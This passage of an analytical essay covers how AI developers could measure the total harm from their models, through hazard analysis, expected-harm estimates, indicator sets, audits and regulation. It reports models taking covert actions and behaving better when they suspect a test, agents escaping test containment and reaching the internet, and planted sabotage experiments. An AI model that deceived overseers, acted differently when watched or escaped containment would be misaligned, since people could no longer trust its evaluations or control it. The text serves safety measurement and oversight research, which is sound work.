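The harm from such refusals can be hard to see in a safety score. Suppose users send a chatbot 50 harmful and 950 harmless requests. A stricter filter cuts the number of harmful answers from 10 to 4 but raises the number of harmless requests refused from 20 to 120. The harmful-answer rate falls by 60%, but whether total harm falls depends on what the 100 additional refused requests were about. Refusing to tell a joke does little harm, but if several of the requests were about the symptoms of an overdose,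 the filter may have done more harm than it prevented.

Developers have responded to this problem. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits, instead of training it mainly to decide whether to refuse. Anthropic has published rates of unnecessary refusal alongside rates of harmful answers. These changes are evidence that developers recognised the trade-off, but they don't establish that a developer had knowingly accepted more refusals to improve a published score.

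*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared many models' results on safety benchmarks with their general capability. Several of the safety scores closely tracked capability, so a developer could improve them just by training a larger model. But on a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, more capable models tended to look more dangerous.

A score that rises with capability can still measure a real benefit. For example, a more capable model may give fewer false answers, which may leave people better off. But the score is misleading when a developer presents it as evidence that the model is safer overall. Ren and colleagues show that developers could easily do this, but we can't tell from the correlation between scores and capability why any developer chose a particular benchmark.

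**Models that recognise a test.** A test score applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding a mistake. In tests, the rate of these actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%.

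The trained models also reasoned more often that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, models misbehaved less if they believed they were being tested and more if they did not. Some of the fall from 13% to 0.4% may therefore not carry over to ordinary use, a problem the researchers reported themselves. The experiment is good evidence that awareness of tests affects the score, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from that awareness.

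Of these AI cases, only the GPT-4o update shows a developer releasing a worse product after optimising a partial metric. The other studies identify ways a safety target could fail. Commercial pressure plausibly leads developers to exploit these weaknesses, but this is conjecture without evidence of how developers chose their targets and what they gave up to meet them.

### A narrow target that worked

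People investigate disasters and write papers about failures, so a collection of famous cases will make targets look worse than they are. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery is one of these cases. The Baker panel noted that BP was not alone in using injury rates to measure process safety, and most refineries that did so had no explosion that year. To estimate how much the practice raised the risk, researchers would need to compare refineries that used it with similar ones that did not. The injury target may also have reduced injuries. The panel thought BP had a relatively effective system for personal safety, and an internal audit found that the injury rate in its refining and marketing business had improved by 12% between 2002 and 2003.

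A narrow target worked in the United States' acid rain programme. A 1990 law capped total sulphur dioxide emissions from electricity generation. The cap did not cover carbon dioxide, other industries or most other damage from burning coal. Each power company needed an allowance for every ton it emitted and could trade allowances with others. A company without enough allowances had to pay a fine and make up the difference later.

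Schmalensee and Stavins (2013), in *The SO₂ Allowance Trading System*, report that power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, even though coal-fired electricity generation rose by 25%. Congress had mainly wanted to protect lakes and forests from acid rain, but most of the benefit came from better human health, because sulphur dioxide also forms fine particles that damage the heart and lungs. Cutting the emissions the law counted therefore also reduced a much larger harm that had played little part in the law's design.

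The design helped too, because the cap applied to total emissions, so companies couldn't meet it merely by emitting less per unit of electricity. Monitors in the chimneys measured emissions continuously. The first phase covered only the dirtiest plants, and companies could have cut emissions there by shifting generation to other plants. The law therefore required companies that reduced output at a covered plant to account for the replacement power.

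Emissions would have fallen somewhat without the programme, because railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal from the western United States cheaper for power stations farther east. The programme is also a famous success, which makes it as unrepresentative as a famous disaster. But it does show that a target can reduce total harm without covering most of it.

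## How to build a set of indicators for the whole boundary

The acid rain programme could measure sulphur dioxide in each chimney. An AI developer has no single place to put a monitor, because harm from its models can arise in a labelling contractor's office, a test environment, another firm's product or a stranger's computer. It needs a set of indicators, which it can build in six steps:

1. State the purpose and the harm boundary.
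2. Find the hazards.
3. Estimate the expected harm from each pathway, meaning each route from a hazard to a harm.
4. Choose indicators.
5. Decide which indicators become targets.
6. Publish what the set leaves out.

The purpose affects all later choices. A board deciding whether to release one model needs to know how much harm the release would add. A regulator comparing companies over several years needs a fixed baseline and the same attribution rule for every company. In the running example, suppose the developer wants to know whether the total harm from its models falls over the next three years. Its boundary then includes all seven sources of harm, whoever is responsible for them.

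### Finding the hazards

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in complex systems, such as aircraft and nuclear power plants. It treats safety as a property of the whole system, because parts that each work as intended can still cause an accident together. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted it to AI through three case studies: a system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The analyst works through four steps:

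1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, within a stated system boundary.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback they receive.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, where taking an action, failing to take it or taking it at the wrong time creates a hazard.
4. Work out why each unsafe action might happen.

In the sepsis case, the losses include a baby's death, wasted time and a breach of patient privacy. One hazard is a misdiagnosis. A doctor might order the wrong test after an alarm, perhaps because the system gives no reason for its warning. The diagram also depends on the hospital's rules. If doctors are allowed to ignore the alarm, it is only feedback, but if they have to act on it, the AI system partly controls the doctor.

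Rismani and colleagues drew three diagrams for each case, covering different parts of development and use. A common problem was missing feedback between teams. For example, the people who train a model often use a dataset that another group collected, and may have no way to tell that group about a fault. A test of the finished model could miss the cause.

STPA describes each unsafe action in five parts. For the Hugging Face breach, they might be:

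- **Controller:** the staff running the test
- **Type of failure:** do not take an action
- **Action:** stopping the test
- **Context:** an alert shows that agents have reached the internet
- **Hazard:** the agents can attack outside systems

This description suggests an indicator, the time between such an alert and the end of the test.

An STPA system boundary includes only what someone in the system can control, so it can be narrower than a harm boundary. For copied models, the analysis should start with the developer's decisions about publishing and guarding the weights.

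The case studies are good evidence that analysts can use STPA on AI. The researchers didn't compare it with other methods, so the studies don't establish that it finds more hazards. None of the three systems was a general-purpose agent. Rismani and colleagues warn that the results depend on the analysts' values, that the work takes time and expertise, and that a poor analysis could give false reassurance.

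### Estimating expected harm

STPA doesn't show how likely or severe each harm is. A method that Malcolm Murray and co-authors published in 2025 can be used after STPA. The method has six steps: define scenarios, model how each leads to harm, estimate the risk without AI, choose indicators, estimate how much risk AI adds, and combine the results.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used this method to look for common thresholds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could all adopt. They calculate the harm from each pathway as

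*expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success*

The AI model's contribution is the difference between this figure with the model and without it. In an invented example involving fraud:

| | Attempts per year | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Without the model | 10,000 | 1% | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| With the model | 15,000 | 2% | $5,000 | $1,500,000 |

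The model adds $1 million a year. If a filter cut attempts back to 10,000 but left the success rate at 2%, the model would still add $500,000. A developer that counted only attempts would think it had solved the problem.

When an attack needs several steps, the analyst estimates its chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each step, assuming the earlier ones have worked. If three steps have chances of 90%, 10% and 50%, the attack succeeds 4.5% of the time. An AI model that makes the first step certain raises this only to 5%, but one that doubles the chance of completing the second step raises it to 9%. Finding a second, independent way to complete the second step, also with a 10% chance, can help almost as much, because at least one of the two ways works 19% of the time.

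For hacking, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. Many of the inputs are their own judgements, and they present the result as an illustration. About 73% of the added cost comes from phishing, email scams and common malware. The calculation leaves out defenders' use of AI, which could substantially reduce losses from those attacks. If it prevented three-quarters of those losses, the added cost would fall to about $31 billion.

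Access matters as much as capability in this calculation. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access, for example by vetting users. Anterola and colleagues don't claim that any existing safeguards achieve this.

Their lowest proposed threshold for hacking would require stronger safeguards for any model that can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network within a fixed computing budget. This threshold doesn't depend on the dollar estimate. In ten attempts each, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never completed the attack, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it twice, and Mythos Preview completed it six times.

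The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky run isn't enough. But with the type of interval it uses, a single success always meets that condition. The opposite error, concluding that a model is safe when it isn't, is more worrying. Ten failures in a row are weak evidence that a model is safe, just as ten years without a disaster are weak evidence that a disaster is unlikely.

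### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues set no equivalent threshold for biological weapons. They wanted an indicator that leading models had not already maxed out, that independent groups had validated, and that covered the whole process from planning to attack. They found none that met all three.

Leading models already score near the maximum on written questions about planning. A virology troubleshooting test still has room for higher scores, but it covers only one stage. Anthropic's trials of how much its models help experts come closest to covering the whole process, but other groups can't replicate them. In those trials, experts' improvement rose from 1.82x with Claude Opus 4 to 1.97x with Opus 4.5, just under a preset warning level of 2x. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals,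 so both changes could be noise.

Sophisticated biological attacks also lack a baseline. Analysts can check a model of cybercrime against many past attacks, but these attacks are too rare for that. Experts can estimate how likely a hypothetical attacker would be to complete each stage, but they have no record to check their estimates against.

Anterola and colleagues don't give a number for the biological harm threshold. They describe the evidence a future threshold would need, especially on the practical stages that are currently hardest for an attacker, and warn that laboratory automation and AI design tools may be making those stages easier. Leaving the number out seems right, as long as nobody treats the missing number as zero. A developer should keep biological harm in its table, mark it "not estimated" and set limits on the relevant capabilities and access.

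### One indicator for each stage

A developer can now choose indicators for the running example. These are invented, and a real developer would need several for the largest sources of harm:

| Source of harm (expected units) | Indicator | Data source | Who holds the data | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection and labelling (4) | Healthy years of life that data workers lose | Anonymous health survey | Independent survey firm | Monitoring |
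| Training and testing (10) | Share of test environments that contain an agent told to escape | Checks by outside security testers | Developer and testing partners | Target |
| Internal use (6) | Share of planted sabotage attempts that oversight catches | Controlled experiments | Developer | Target, if outsiders design the attempts |
| Own chat product (30) | Total harm from harmful answers | Human review of randomly chosen conversations, plus follow-up surveys | Developer | Target |
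| Other firms' products (20) | Confirmed harm to those firms' customers | Incident reports required by contract | Deployers | Monitoring |
| Deliberate misuse (15) | Victims' losses traced to the model | Victim surveys, bank records and account logs | Banks, police and developer | Monitoring |
| Copied, modified or stolen models (15) | Share of simulated thefts of the weights that security stops | Tests by outside security testers | Developer | Target for theft only |

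The chat indicator counts total harm, so the developer can't meet its target just by lowering the rate of harmful answers. The developer also controls the product and can let outsiders check a sample of conversations.

The number of incidents reported by other firms would make a poor target, because the developer could lower it by making incidents harder to report. The number of break-ins during testing has the same problem. Anthropic found its break-ins only by searching old test runs, and a target of zero would have given staff a reason not to search. Asking outsiders to test containment avoids this problem, although the developer should still record actual break-ins.

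The internal-use indicator comes from *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which suggests instructing an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled environment and measuring how often the company's oversight catches the sabotage. The paper points out that this doesn't show how often an AI system would attempt sabotage without being told to.

Their paper is a useful model because it sets out who could collect each kind of data. It proposes 14 metrics and discusses each one's feasibility, limitations and sensitivity. Some of its suggestions are:

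| Who collects the data | What they could collect |
|---|---|
| Companies | Lists of actions that AI systems may take without approval; defects in AI-generated work, grouped by how closely people checked it |
| Governments | Confidential reports of AI systems subverting research and of AI use in high-stakes decisions, perhaps combined into industry totals |
| Third parties | Estimates of research staff numbers and computing use from public sources; survey and time-tracking tools |

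Chan and colleagues consider the permission lists one of the easiest metrics for companies to start with and the study of defects one of the hardest. They also recommend reading metrics together. For example, greater use of AI in important decisions is more worrying if the defects in its work are also increasing. Most of these metrics measure how far AI has automated research and how much oversight it needs, so they can't replace a count of harm.

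### Combining indicators into targets

A developer could set one target for a weighted sum of everything it measures. Suppose it aims to reduce estimated harm from 100 units to 95. It cuts the chat product's harm from 30 units to 15, but security weakens and harm from copied models rises from 15 to 24. The total falls to 94, so the developer meets its target.

Separate minimum conditions would prevent the gain from offsetting the loss. If the developer also had to keep every source of harm within 10% of its starting level, the limit for copied models would be 16.5 units, and the developer would fail.

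If the estimates are accurate, the weighted sum gives the better answer here, because total harm fell by 6 units. Minimum conditions can also block worthwhile changes. For example, a change that cut chat harm by 15 units but raised harm to data workers from 4 to 5 would reduce total harm by 14 units, but it would break the 10% rule.

The estimate for copied models was highly uncertain, ranging from 5 to 45 units, so the actual rise could easily have been much larger than the recorded 9. Minimum conditions are most useful for harms this uncertain, for possible catastrophes, and where it would be unfair to offset harm to one group with gains for another. They also don't require a common unit of harm.

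Too many conditions would produce false alarms. If each of seven indicators had a 5% chance of missing its limit by chance, independently of the others, at least one would miss about 30% of the time. The developer could reduce this problem by combining the harms in its chat product, where it has good records, into one severity-weighted sum, and keeping separate conditions for containment, oversight and the security of the weights. Even if it met all these targets, whether total harm fell would depend on leakage and on growth in the harm it didn't count.

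### Publishing what the set leaves out

An indicator for each stage doesn't mean 100% coverage. Suppose the developer's records capture this much of the harm:

| Source of harm | Total | Captured | Missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Data collection and labelling | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Own chat product | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| Other firms' products | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Deliberate misuse | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Training and testing, internal use, and copied models | 31 | 0 | 31 |
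| **Total** | **100** | **47** | **53** |

The last three sources have only leading indicators, which measure none of the harm itself. The set therefore has 47% coverage, even though it includes an indicator from every stage.

A useful public statement would give the 47%, the 31 units that the developer tracks only through leading indicators, and the 22 other units missing from its records. It would explain each gap, identify who holds the missing data and state when the developer will review the list. It would also list harms that the 100 units leave out, such as the erosion of democratic norms or a biological attack. Readers could then see that a missing figure means the amount of harm is unknown, not zero.

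### How far companies have got

Companies' published safety frameworks fall well short of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 51%, so companies could improve a great deal just by copying one another.

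Several of the steps above are among the companies' weakest areas. No company scored more than 10% for committing to look for new kinds of risk, and none published the probability and severity of the risks it had identified. Most frameworks covered two to four areas of risk, but only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they had left others out.

The overall scores are weighted averages, so a high score in one area can offset a low score in another. Microsoft scored 18% overall and NVIDIA 16%, but Microsoft scored only 7% for identifying risks, while NVIDIA scored at least 11% in all four areas assessed. If each area required at least 10%, NVIDIA would pass and Microsoft would fail.

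Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, so a company could score well and then ignore its framework, or score badly despite good unpublished practices. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that they reviewed. They disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2026) covers more than frameworks. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven experts graded the companies, each within their own expertise. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received Fs. The overall grade is an average, so Anthropic's C+ includes a D+ for its preparations for existential risks.

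The index's section on current harms relies mainly on benchmarks and documented incidents. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this "likely understates the true scope of harm", since it leaves out effects such as environmental damage and users' loss of independent thinking. The evidence also stops at 3 June 2026, so it doesn't cover the July break-in at Hugging Face. The index is useful for comparing companies' practices, but its grades can't be converted into a share of harm.

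### Checking coverage from outside

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine whole companies, including their security, governance and internal use of AI. Auditors would see confidential information and could choose their own metrics instead of just checking the company's. That freedom is important for coverage, because an auditor who only confirmed that metric A read 30 would miss the other 70 units.

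An auditor could also test how much an indicator misses by planting conversations with known harms in a copy of the chat system. If the developer's reviewers found 70 out of 100, that would be evidence that the indicator misses about 30% of similar harms. The test would not cover harm in other firms' products. To measure that, the auditor would need access to deployers' records or a survey of their customers.

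Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the second, which they want the most advanced companies to reach soon, relies less on what the company says. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and they say the third and fourth aren't yet feasible. An audit can also go out of date within days as a company changes its models, so Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

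The proposed audits cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI. This is much broader than metric A, but harm to data workers doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. Even a good auditor could miss it unless someone had included it in the boundary.

### Who should choose the boundary

Developers know their systems best, but they benefit from leaving harms out of the indicators. Auditors are more independent, though they may hesitate to widen the boundary if the developer pays them and can hire someone else next year. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and want to explore other ways of paying for audits.

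Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, would give the decision to governments. A government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum frequency of fraudulent transactions, and license private regulators that could show they achieved them. AI companies would have to buy services from one of these regulators, which would compete to find better methods. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules, while industry bodies lack the democratic authority to decide which harms society should accept. (Clark worked at Anthropic and Hadfield was affiliated with OpenAI when they wrote the paper.)

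This is a sensible division of labour, but every private regulator would have the same gaps as the government's chosen outcomes. A limit on the frequency of fraudulent transactions could miss growth in their number or size. Companies might also choose the most lenient regulator, so the government would need to check the results independently and revoke licences when necessary. Hadfield and Clark do want governments to set rules that protect the integrity of the market.

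AI risk bonds would let developers and investors set the boundary. Under this proposal, a developer sells a bond, and the investors' money goes into escrow. If an event defined in the bond (the trigger) occurs, some or all of the money compensates the victims. Otherwise, investors get it back with interest. Each developer defines its own trigger, on the theory that nobody can list every AI failure in advance and that investors will demand higher interest if the trigger is vague, lenient or too narrow.

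Investors in risk bonds have reason to dislike a vague trigger, because they can't tell when they might lose their money. A narrow trigger makes a loss less likely, but it also rewards the developer for leaving harms out. Suppose a $100 million bond pays out in full if its trigger occurs. If a broad trigger has a 3% chance of occurring each year, investors need about $3 million a year in extra interest to cover the expected loss. If a narrow one has a 1% chance, they need about $1 million, so the developer pays less. Risk bonds could compensate victims quickly, but a regulator would need to set the minimum range of harms a trigger must include before relying on them for coverage.

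Deciding which harms to count is partly a value judgment, so a public body is the best candidate to set the minimum boundary. It could require developers to include at least the seven sources in the running example, while letting them add others and choose many of their own methods. Auditors could then check the figures and the list of omissions.

### Counting computing power instead

A regulator could avoid much of this work by limiting inputs, such as the computing power used to train a model. A developer can estimate computing power before training starts, and a regulator can check it against records of chips and electricity. This limit requires no common unit of harm, baseline or attribution rule. Larger training runs also tend to produce more capable models, which can do more damage. If nobody can measure total harm well, a crude figure that everyone can check may seem better than a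 complex one that developers can manipulate.

But training compute stays the same when the amount of harm changes. In Anterola and colleagues' calculations, the same model could be acceptable for use inside a company and unacceptable for public release. A developer that published the weights would greatly increase the possible harm without changing the compute figure. Anterola and colleagues also cite tests in which models did up to 59% better in the simulated network attack when they could process ten times as much text. That extra computing happens after training, so a limit on training compute would not cover it.

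A fixed limit would also go out of date, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warned. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every year, performance that once took 10²⁶ operations would take only about 3% as many after five years. A regulator could keep lowering the limit, but it would need evidence about capability or harm to know how far.

The acid rain programme avoided a similar mistake by capping emissions instead of the amount of coal that power stations burned. This rewarded power stations for switching to coal with less sulphur, which a cap on coal would not have done.

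Compute is still useful for deciding which developers have to measure harm, because a regulator needs to know that before the measurements exist. Compute would be a poor target for developers, because they could meet it by training a smaller model and then sell that model to anyone, with no safeguards.
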